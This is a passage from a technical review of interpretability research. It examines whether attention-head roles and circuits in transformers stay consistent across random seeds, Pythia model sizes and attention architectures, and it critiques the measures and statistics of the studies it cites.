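A description this broad could fit almost anything, so it needs to predict something. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network uses *m* randomly chosen frequencies for addition modulo *n*, the right answer's logit will exceed every other by at least *δm*, with probability at least *ρ*, whenever

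$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For *n* = 113, *δ* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.9, the formula gives six frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight in their networks. The formula also implies that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of *n*, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and feed-forward networks over a wide range of moduli. The abstract description therefore captures something the three kinds of network have in common.

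Researchers have not settled on one level of description. *On the geometry and topology of representations* agrees with McCracken and colleagues, while *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still presents the clock and the pizza as different algorithms for the same task. Both views can be right because editing a network's weights requires knowing which circuit it contains, while the abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many frequencies a new network will use.

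The choice of coordinates can also hide a similarity. Earlier work on modular multiplication reported that transformers use all frequencies, without the sparse pattern found for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* analyses such a network after relabelling each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the exponents 2 and 4. Multiplication thus becomes addition with a smaller modulus. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the idea to a class of tasks, treating modular addition and bitwise XOR as cases of one problem.

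Researchers disagree about what even a single network computes when it composes permutations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks multiply matrices, although they differ in which matrices they use. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied permutation networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. They suggest that networks may use approximate cosets for both permutations and modular addition, but they trained networks only on modular addition, so this remains a conjecture for permutations. It is premature to ask whether two permutation networks share an algorithm until researchers agree on how to describe one.

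Chughtai and colleagues' counts are still useful because they show how often each set of matrices appeared. The researchers trained 50 networks on permutations of five objects, changing only the seed. Most networks used two of the six possible sets, typically the same two, and one set never appeared. The simplest set consistently developed first. The exact sets varied between runs, but the proportions were far from random. A general claim about component roles could likewise state how often a role appears across training runs.

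### How much attention heads differ between copies of one model

Copies of the same language model trained from different random starts differ from one another, so a difference between model sizes must be larger than the difference between copies before it can be attributed to size. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured the differences between copies in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 1,210 GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. Each configuration had 50 copies, except the 12-layer ones, which had five each.

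Their measure does not require anyone to name a head's role. It compares attention patterns, which are weights between tokens and so mean the same thing in every copy. The researchers take a head *h* in copy *m* and compute the cosine similarity between its attention matrix and that of each head in the same layer of another copy. Cosine similarity treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and is 1 if the lists are proportional. They average the result over a set *P* of prompts, keep the best match, and repeat this for all the other copies:

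$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \; \max_{j} \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\left(A_h^{(m)}(p), \, A_j^{(n)}(p)\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of copies, $A_h^{(m)}(p)$ is the head's attention matrix on prompt *p*, and *j* runs over the candidate heads in copy *n*. If a head's best matches in three other copies have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its stability is 0.7. A head with a best match of 0.7 in every copy would get the same score, so the average does not show whether a head is slightly different everywhere or missing from some copies.

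In one model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Other configurations had the same dip. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers also widened as models got deeper. This matters for comparisons between sizes because a larger model may vary more between seeds than a smaller one.

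A stability of 0.70 sounds fairly high, but heads with quite different behaviour can also look similar on this measure. Consider a head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. On a prompt of *n* tokens, the cosine similarity of their attention matrices is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n}}{n}}$$

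if the first token attends to itself in both. This is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50, because a short prompt leaves few places for attention to go. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and attribute this to greater variation in how tokens interact. Part of the fall may simply come from the measure, since even unrelated heads look more alike on short prompts.

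Taking the best match also raises the score, because adding candidates can only improve the best match or leave it unchanged. Larger models tend to have a higher top score for any role for the same reason. When Bali and colleagues let heads match with heads in any layer of the other copy, stability rose slightly, which they attributed to the larger pool. Their gap between layers was also somewhat smaller with 16 heads per layer than with eight, perhaps partly because there were more candidates. Comparing stability between model sizes would require equal pools, for example eight randomly chosen candidates from each layer. Two heads can also have the same best match, so a high average does not guarantee a one-to-one correspondence.

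The score also depends on how similar the heads within a layer are to each other. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers resembled their neighbours least, while those in early and late layers were more interchangeable. If all the heads in a layer behave alike, almost any of them will have a good match in another copy. So high stability in the first layer may not mean that each head there has its own counterpart. Showing that would require each head to match its partner in the other copy better than it matches the other heads in its own layer.

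Some of the variation depends on the training method. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward layers, but only slightly in shallow models with feed-forward layers. Prediction quality hardly changed, so two training methods can produce models that predict about equally well but differ in how reproducible their heads are.

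Heads that vary between copies may still be important. When the researchers ablated heads one at a time, the less stable heads in later layers tended to matter more to the model's predictions. But the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, so they barely support the paper's suggestion that the most critical components may be the hardest to replicate. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, though the researchers used a different similarity measure for each. If this difference holds, copies of a model may have the same information available at each layer but split the computation among heads differently.

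### Previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia

Trott looked at one role instead of whole attention patterns, and compared seeds and sizes in the same experiment. He used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), which gives 36 models trained on the same data. At 16 points in training, he ran each model on ten English stories and measured how much attention every head gave to the previous token. For a sentence of *n* tokens the score is

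$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the weight that head *h* gives to token *i* − 1 when processing token *i*. A score of 0.6 means that, on average, 60% of the head's attention goes to the previous token. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model over the course of training.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across the models. Changes in the top score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

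These correlations are weaker evidence of a match than they seem. Most of the 16 measurements fall at or before step 1,000, when scores are still low or only starting to rise. Any two curves that stay low until then and are high afterwards will correlate strongly, even if they describe different roles. Correlation also doesn't depend on the curves' heights, so a curve that rises to 0.5 can correlate perfectly with one that rises to 0.9. The correlations are good evidence that previous-token attention forms at a similar time in these models, but they can't be used to distinguish it from another role that forms at the same time.

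Position was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little other agreement. The positional results, unlike those about timing, also changed when Trott used a different measure, dividing a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one.

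Bali and colleagues found that most heads had their best match at the same depth in another copy, but matches for middle-layer heads often fell in a neighbouring layer, as happened with Trott's heads in Pythia-14M. Depth is therefore useful for narrowing a search, but a head's absence from one layer is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Trott also found that in larger models, previous-token attention started earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Trott used nine seeds, so it is unlikely that a few unusual training runs produced these trends. However, the larger models also have more heads (the four models have 24, 48, 144 and 384), and having more heads tends to raise the top score. This could account for part of the higher peak, and perhaps part of the earlier start, since Trott calculated both from the top-scoring head. Repeating the comparison with 24 randomly chosen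 heads from each model would show how much of the trend remains.

Trott acknowledges that the experiment measured attention, not causal role. Some heads with the attention pattern expected for a role can be removed without harm. The study therefore shows that an attention pattern recurs across seeds and model sizes, but it did not test whether the heads that produce the pattern have the same causal role in each model.

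### How far a circuit changes with the inputs

Even within one trained model, repeating a search for a circuit can give a different result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) therefore treats a circuit as a statistical estimate that varies with the data used to find it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

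The researchers used a copying task. A model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. It should continue with the target word. The researchers drew all the words in a sequence from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common, or from a mixture. For each of these five conditions, they generated three independent sets of sequences and ran the ACDC circuit search on each set, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

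They compared circuits by their edges, the connections between components. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the table, the possible edges are all the connections the search could choose from.

| Model | Possible edges | Overlap, same frequency band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
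| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4B, two searches with the same kind of words found circuits with an overlap of 0.385. If each circuit had 1,000 edges, they would share about 556 of them. Since repeating a search on one model can give this result, the same overlap between two different models would not by itself show that they work differently. Changing the frequency band lowered the overlap by only 0.013 to 0.032.

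Overlap was also lower in the larger models. The proportion of edges that appeared in all five conditions fell from 65.5% in Pythia-70M to 15.4% in Pythia-1.4B. This could mean that larger models develop separate machinery for rare and common words. If so, the edges found only with rare words should help mainly with rare words, and the researchers tested whether they do.

One experiment started with the edges common to all five bands, added those found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average improvement on the other bands divided by the improvement on the edges' own band. If the added edges raised accuracy by 50 percentage points on their own band and by an average of 48 on the others, transfer efficiency would be 96%. The measured values ranged from 81.4% in Pythia-70M to 97.0% in Pythia-1.4B. The edges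 that seemed specific to one band helped almost equally with all of them, and only 1–2% of those edges turned up in every repeated search.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. It is a scale artefact when it appears to increase with model size. The induction circuit, the main copying mechanism, was almost entirely shared between conditions. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

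To check that their circuit comparison could detect specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the comparison detected the difference. It could still miss very small effects, and the researchers did not examine whether different features inside a component handle rare and common words. The result also applies only to changes in vocabulary. Changes to the form of the task can matter more, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* showed with 136 pairs of task variants.

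The unit of comparison affects how stable a circuit looks. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, taking the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect. They then measured what share of each circuit's components appeared in the circuits for at least half the examples. The median was 88.6% for heads and feed-forward layers, and 3.9% for individual neurons. Yet the neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks: ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Comparing large components therefore makes models look alike partly because every task uses them, but when single neurons are compared, even two examples of the same task can look unrelated.

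The choice of search method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani repeated their search with another method of estimating each component's effect. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Readers therefore cannot tell whether two models differ by comparing results from papers that used a different search method on each.

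### When a difference between sizes counts

Seeds and input samples both produce differences that have nothing to do with size. A difference between a small and a large model counts as evidence about size only if it is clearly greater than the differences between retrained copies and between repeated samples of inputs. Suppose a researcher measures a role in *R* seeds at each of two sizes, using *K* independent samples of inputs per seed. If both sizes vary equally, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

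$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{K}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{sample}}$ are the standard deviations due to seeds and to samples. Take 0.05 and 0.04 as illustrative values, and suppose the larger model scores 0.08 higher. With one seed and one sample at each size, the difference is 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Using 100 samples raises this only to 1.1, because more prompts do not show how the model would have turned out after another training run. Nine seeds with one sample each raise it to 2.7.

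Researchers can easily draw new prompts, but retraining a large model is expensive. In Trott's experiment, the largest Pythia models trained from different seeds have 410 million parameters. Variation among small models may also be a poor guide to variation among large ones, since Bali and colleagues found larger differences between copies in the middle layers of deeper models. A study that compares one small model with one model of several billion parameters therefore cannot show that size caused the differences it finds.

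## Which roles persist as models of one family grow?

Models of one family share a design and usually their training data, so comparing them is the simplest way to see how size affects a role. A role can persist in one respect and change in another. A larger model may divide the same job among more heads, place it in different layers, or use the same heads for a broader job.

### The first studies across sizes

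Induction heads were among the first roles that researchers followed across many model sizes. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, with one training run of each. The smallest had one layer and no feed-forward part, and the largest had about 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which is called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th:

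$$\text{in-context learning} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, regardless of model size. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

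Two things that happen together need not be connected, so the researchers also changed the models' design. Induction normally needs two layers because an earlier head has to supply information about the previous token. They let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key at position *j*, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it earlier. The minimum model size for induction therefore seems to come from a missing step in the computation, not from too few parameters.

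The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations, but none on their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training. They argue that the simplest explanation is the same mechanism at every size, because all their measurements look alike from small models to large. The best reason for doubt, which they also give, is that larger models have more heads, so other pairs of cooperating heads could form in the same window and account for much of the improvement. The study gives good evidence that induction heads exist at all these sizes, but less evidence about how much large models rely on them.

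Xu later ran some of the missing ablations, and removing the induction heads made induction collapse in every model tested. The link to previous-token heads also seems to hold in larger models. In Pythia-1B, removing eight previous-token heads, none of them an induction head, cut accuracy on the induction test from 4.05% to zero. Accuracy was 4.40% when random heads were removed instead. However, Xu reports the same 4.40% as the control for removing only three induction heads, so the control may not match the eight-head ablation.

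In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They found a small set of heads that pick out the letter of the correct answer. Their account of these heads worked for the usual answer labels but only partly for randomised ones. The study showed that circuit methods can be applied to a model of this size, but describing the heads in one large model does not show whether smaller models have them.

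In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday", and found them in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues later followed successor heads through the training of several Pythia models. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the test for successor heads from its description. The test passes each number, day or month through the model's first feed-forward layer and the head's output weights. The head's score is the proportion of items for which the correct successor gets the highest value on the list. Because the test doesn't account for where the head attends, it shows what the head could write, but not whether the model uses it. Tigges and colleagues therefore scored only heads that belonged to the circuit for a task.

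### Four tasks in the Pythia models

The study by Tigges and colleagues is the most thorough comparison of roles within one family. It covers the IOI task and three others:

- **Greater-than:** after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should prefer numbers above 32.
- **Gendered pronoun:** after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", it should prefer "he" to "she".
- **Subject-verb agreement:** after "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

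For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, and repeated the search at checkpoints throughout training. Not every model went through every analysis, partly because the largest were too expensive to search:

| Analysis | Pythia models included |
|---|---|
| Performance on the tasks | 70 million to 12 billion parameters |
| Circuit search | 70 million to 2.8 billion |
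| Steps of the IOI algorithm | 160 million to 2.8 billion |
| Individual heads gaining and losing roles | 160 million only |

The study's title says that circuit analyses are consistent across scale. The evidence about the internal mechanism covers only models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For the two largest models, the study gives only performance scores.

#### Timing

Roles appeared at similar points in training in all the models searched. In most of them, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and success on the greater-than task followed immediately. Successor heads, which support that task, formed at about the same time. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, at the same time as the IOI ability or just before it. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of repeated words, also formed in this period, but at speeds that varied by model.

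One possible explanation is that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. All Pythia models train on the same data, so they would encounter uses for each skill equally often. They also process the same number of tokens per training step, about 2.1 million, so we cannot tell from Pythia whether a role needs 2 billion tokens or roughly 1,000 weight updates. Telling these apart would require training models of one size with different batch sizes.

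Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the IOI task fastest, while the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models learned it only about as fast as Pythia-160M. Tigges and colleagues suggest that a limit on how quickly the necessary heads can form may determine how fast a model learns the task. They did not examine the heads of the two largest models, so this explanation remains a guess for those models.

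#### Heads change while the algorithm stays

A head may lose its role during training. Besides the name mover that stopped moving names partway through training, Pythia-160M's main successor head lost its role towards the end, while another head six layers later became a stronger successor head. The model's performance stayed steady through these changes.

Tigges and colleagues wanted to know whether the algorithm also stayed the same, so they worked out the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M at the end of training. It has three steps:

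1. Induction heads detect that one name has already appeared twice. In some models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, help with this.
2. S-inhibition heads pass on this information, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. Name movers copy the other name to the output, and copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated one.

For each step, the researchers compared the effect of the heads they had identified with the effect of all the heads that could contribute. If $e_h$ is the effect of head *h* on the next part of the circuit, and *C* is the set of identified heads, then

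$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\sum_{h \in C} |e_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_h|}$$

If the effects of the name movers and copy-suppression heads add up to 2.1, and the effects of all heads add up to 3, the share is 70%. A falling share would mean the model had begun to rely on heads outside the known algorithm.

The shares were generally above 50% and exceeded 70% for the last step. They stayed level even when individual heads gained or lost roles, and were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters solve IOI in much the same way. However, Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of other sizes.

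Some tests for membership of *C* were stricter than others. A name mover needed a copying score above 10%, but a head for the first step needed only an above-average score for induction or duplicate tokens, after which the researchers inspected its attention patterns. A loose test can raise the share explained in any model by including heads that mainly do something else. Reporting how many heads passed in each model would show whether this matters more in larger models.

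#### Larger models use larger circuits

The correlation between circuit size and model size was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Tigges and colleagues describe this growth as a diffusion of roles, in which more heads perform the same function instead of each becoming more specialised.

The correlations are uncertain because each rests on at most six points, one for each Pythia size between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for the greater-than task does. All four correlations are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they are not independent tests because the tasks were run on the same models. To show diffusion directly, researchers would need to count the heads in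 each role at each size.

The set of components in a circuit was more stable over training in the larger models. Each checkpoint's circuit overlapped more with earlier ones on average, and the overlap had fewer sudden drops. The drops were fewer partly because of circuit size. Replacing one component in a circuit of 10 reduces the overlap to 9 out of 11, or 82%, but replacing one in a circuit of 100 reduces it only to 98%. If each component is equally likely to be replaced whatever the size of the circuit, the overlap will vary less at random in a larger circuit. That would not explain the higher average, which suggests some real difference in stability.

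The researchers state two main limits. Their tasks are simple enough for small models, and harder ones may allow a greater variety of solutions. They also studied only one model family, Pythia, so the similarities could come from its shared design and data. The evidence on attention heads comes almost entirely from IOI and greater-than, because the circuits for gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement consist mainly of feed-forward layers. The researchers tested the algorithm step by step across model sizes only for IOI.

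### Does a constant share of heads specialise?

Xu claims more generally that about 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models of 124 to 410 million parameters. If this share held in larger models, researchers could predict how many heads are specialised before searching for any particular role.

Xu's method starts by ranking heads according to how much their output changes with the text. The output of one head on 2,000 prompts forms a matrix, whose singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the output extends in each direction. The participation ratio summarises how many directions the head uses:

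$$PR = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The ratio is 1 for a head that always writes in the same direction and 20 for a head whose output is spread evenly over 20 directions. Xu adds up the ratio over training, so heads whose output stays spread over many directions rank highest.

Xu then takes the heads at the top of the list and tests whether each has one of six attention patterns: induction, the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the first token, the current token itself, or the few tokens just before it. A head counts as specialised if it gives the relevant position at least 30 times the baseline attention. The result depends on how much of the model the list covers:

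| Model | Heads in model | Length of list | Share of heads on list | Specialised heads found | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 144 | 30 | 20.8% | 28 | 19.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 30 | 20.8% | 27 | 18.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 30 | 7.8% | 27 | 7.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80 | 20.8% | 65 | 16.9% |

(For Pythia-160M, Xu gives 27 specialised heads in one place and 28 in another.)

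If Xu listed the top 30 heads for every model, the share of specialised heads would appear to fall from 19% in Pythia-160M to 7% in Pythia-410M. This drop would be an artefact of model size, because 30 heads make up 21% of the smaller model's heads but only 8% of the larger model's. Xu avoids this by listing the top 80 heads for Pythia-410M, which is also 21%.

But matching the lists this way largely determines the answer. The specialised share is the product of two numbers:

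$$\frac{\text{specialised heads}}{\text{all heads}} = \frac{\text{heads on list}}{\text{all heads}} \times \frac{\text{specialised heads}}{\text{heads on list}}$$

Xu fixed the first factor at 20.8%, and the second was between 81% and 93%, so their product had to be between 17% and 19%. Lists half as long would have given about 9–10% for all three models, which would have looked just as constant. Xu's data do show that most of the top-ranked heads in each model have a recognisable attention pattern.

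Testing every head instead of a list gives very different results. Xu reports that at least 70% of the heads in Pythia-410M meet the same 30-fold threshold for attending to the first token, compared with about 20% in the GPT-2-style model. Many language models give the first token a lot of attention regardless of the text, so heads that meet this threshold may not be specialised. Including or excluding them changes the total more than model size does.

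Xu offers two further pieces of evidence. First, the ranking scores fall off at a similar point in each model, after 16–21% of the heads. This point does not depend on choosing a list length, but it describes how varied the heads' output is, not whether the heads have roles. Second, 18.1% of heads in Pythia-160M and 18.5% in Pythia-410M passed Xu's chance-baseline test for induction. However, 25.8% passed in Pythia-1B, so the share is not constant even within the Pythia family. Xu calls the range of sizes behind the original claim eightfold, but 410 million is only 3.3 times 124 million.

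The longer list also changes which roles seem common. In Pythia-410M, going from 30 heads to 80 raises the number of first-token heads from 3 to 20, while the number classed as induction heads stays at one. Yet Pythia-410M has eleven heads above Xu's 50-fold threshold for induction, most of them missing from its top-30 list. A ranking of generally active heads is therefore a poor way to count the heads in one role. The top-30 lists have five induction heads for the GPT-2-style model, two for Pythia-160M and one for Pythia-410M, but this decline doesn't show that induction fades as models grow.

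Xu also argues that induction circuits stay small, at 3 to 11 heads, and do not grow in proportion to the total number of heads. At the 50-fold threshold, Pythia-410M has 11 induction heads out of 384 (2.9%) and Pythia-1B has 3 out of 128 (2.3%). These counts fit a constant share at least as well as a constant number. Pythia-2.8B would be a better test because it has 1,024 heads, so a constant share predicts around 25 induction heads.

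### Does a role keep the same scope?

A head may pass the same test in a small and a large model but perform a wider range of functions in the large one. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, examined this with ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, here the adjective.

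Each model's ability to separate meanings was tested on 504 pairs of sentences for which people had rated how related the two uses of a word were. The test compared these ratings with the distance between the model's internal representations of the word in the two sentences. The proportion of the variation in human ratings that the distances explained ($R^2$) was 0.15 in Pythia-14M, 0.52 in Pythia-410M and 0.60 in Pythia-6.9B, the best of the nine sizes tested. The agreement among people was 0.64.

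The researchers then studied the heads of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M in detail. In Pythia-14M, one head in layer 3 gave the disambiguating word 76% of its attention. But in the original sentences this word always comes right before the ambiguous one, so a previous-token head would do the same. When the researchers inserted words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of". A different head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Neither head worked well when the disambiguating word was a verb, as in "He swung the bat".

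Several heads in Pythia-410M passed both tests. At least four attended to the disambiguating word whether it was a noun or a verb, and two of these also did so when other words came in between. Rivière and Trott tentatively suggest that larger models have room for heads with more abstract functions.

However, Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has only 24, which could explain the difference on its own. If only the four named heads in Pythia-410M work for both nouns and verbs, a random sample of 24 of its heads would contain none of them about 77% of the time. So Pythia-14M would probably have no such heads even if they were equally common in both models.

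Ablating the candidate heads had a much larger effect in the smaller model. Rivière and Trott set the weights that control a head's attention to zero, so its attention no longer depended on the text. In Pythia-14M, ablating the candidate heads lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than ablating other heads in the same layer, a difference of about a fifth of the model's score. In Pythia-410M, the difference was 0.001 on average across layers, and they found no effect in the layer that performed best. So the heads with the most flexible attention in Pythia-410M were hardly necessary for the task.

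The larger model may still use attention to separate meanings. One head is 4% of Pythia-14M's heads but 0.3% of Pythia-410M's, and other heads may do the same work. The researchers also chose the heads in Pythia-410M for their flexibility across several kinds of sentence, but measured the effect of ablating them only on the original kind. Ablating larger groups of these heads, and testing the model on the modified sentences too, would show whether the heads share a role.

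Olsson and colleagues also found heads with a wide scope in a larger model, which has 13 billion parameters. These heads pass the strict induction test on random tokens and do more abstract work too. One helps to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in the other language. Another handles made-up lists in which, for example, a month and an animal get the label 0 and a colour and a fruit get the label 3. It gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, even when the words differ.

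*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied this looser kind of induction in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5. It found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match on more abstract similarities. One middle-layer head matches words in poetry by sound, then copies what followed the earlier word, as a literal induction head would. When a line ends in "gleam", the head attends to the line break after an earlier line ending in "dream", and so predicts another line break.

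This difference is between layers of one model, so it does not show that induction becomes looser as models grow, but it suggests how that could happen. A head can match only what earlier layers have represented, and a deeper model has more layers in which to build abstract representations before an induction head reads them. Testing this would require running literal and looser versions of the induction test on every model size in a family.

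Tests for literal copying can miss looser forms of induction. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues describe scores 0.85 for attending to the expected position but only 0.20 for copying, so a study that required a high copying score would not count it as an induction head. If larger models have more heads of this kind, these tests will increasingly underestimate how much induction those models do.

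Narrow tests can also make a head's role seem more specific than it is. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had linked to answering multiple-choice questions, and found no such questions among the texts that activated it most. The head also helped the model classify sentiment and follow a dialogue. Their best guess is that it finds whichever earlier content the model is about to repeat. The heads that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla might likewise have a broader function.

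Other heads have several functions with no obvious connection. An early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 helps to track line width, but it also links the parts of a long word that the tokeniser has split and the two parts of a year such as 1776. Its attention between the parts of a year is strong only for the years 1000 to 1986. A researcher who tested this head in several model sizes using only line widths could conclude that its role was unchanged and miss changes in its other two functions.

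### What holds with size

The findings so far are strongest on whether a role exists and weakest on how far it extends.

| Property | Evidence from models of different sizes | Does it hold as models grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Induction heads in every model with two or more layers that Olsson and colleagues tested; name movers in Pythia from 160M to 2.8B | Yes, for a few simple roles |
| Number | Larger circuits in larger Pythia models; 11 induction heads in Pythia-410M but 3 in Pythia-1B | No, and researchers do not yet know what sets the number |
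| Location | Word-sense heads halfway through Pythia-14M but mostly in the first sixth of Pythia-410M | Not reliably |
| Timing | Induction heads and name movers form within the first 8 billion tokens | Yes, within Pythia |
| Scope | More flexible attention in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-14M, but little effect from ablation | Not known |

Location is unreliable partly because it varies even among models of the same size. Rivière and Trott found that in nine Pythia-14M models trained from different seeds, the head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the models and layer 4 in the others. Some roles may have more consistent locations. Xu found the strongest previous-token head between a quarter and a third of the way through Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, but studied only one training run of each.

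More than one study supports the timing, since Trott's previous-token heads emerged at about the same point as the heads that Tigges and colleagues followed. Both studies used Pythia, but Olsson and colleagues found a similar window for induction in their own models, which makes it less likely that this timing is peculiar to Pythia. There is no such check for name movers or successor heads.

Someone who had studied only Pythia-160M could have predicted that Pythia-2.8B would contain name movers and S-inhibition heads, and roughly when the name movers would form, but not which heads these would be or how many. They would also have missed the duplicate-token heads.

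## Which roles survive a change of architecture or training recipe?

Models from different families can differ in architecture (the parts a model has and how they connect) and in training recipe (the data, the tokeniser, the amount of training and any later fine-tuning). Developers usually change both at once, so if a role looks different in two families, either change could be the cause. The most informative comparisons use models that share an architecture or a training recipe, but few such comparisons exist.

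### Grouped query attention

In the original transformer design, multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. While generating text, the model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, which becomes expensive for long texts. Grouped query attention (GQA) saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values, here called a value head for short. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n$ value heads, each value head serves $r = h/n$ query heads. Counting from zero, query head $i$ computes

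$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

where $d$ is the length of a head's query vector, softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$ is $i/r$ rounded down. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two value heads per layer, so query heads 0 to 5 use one value head and 6 to 11 use the other. Heads in a group can attend to different tokens, but they all draw on the same values.

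In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer heads and matters more than model size. The study compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. It covers IOI, induction on random tokens, and factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is". For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance.

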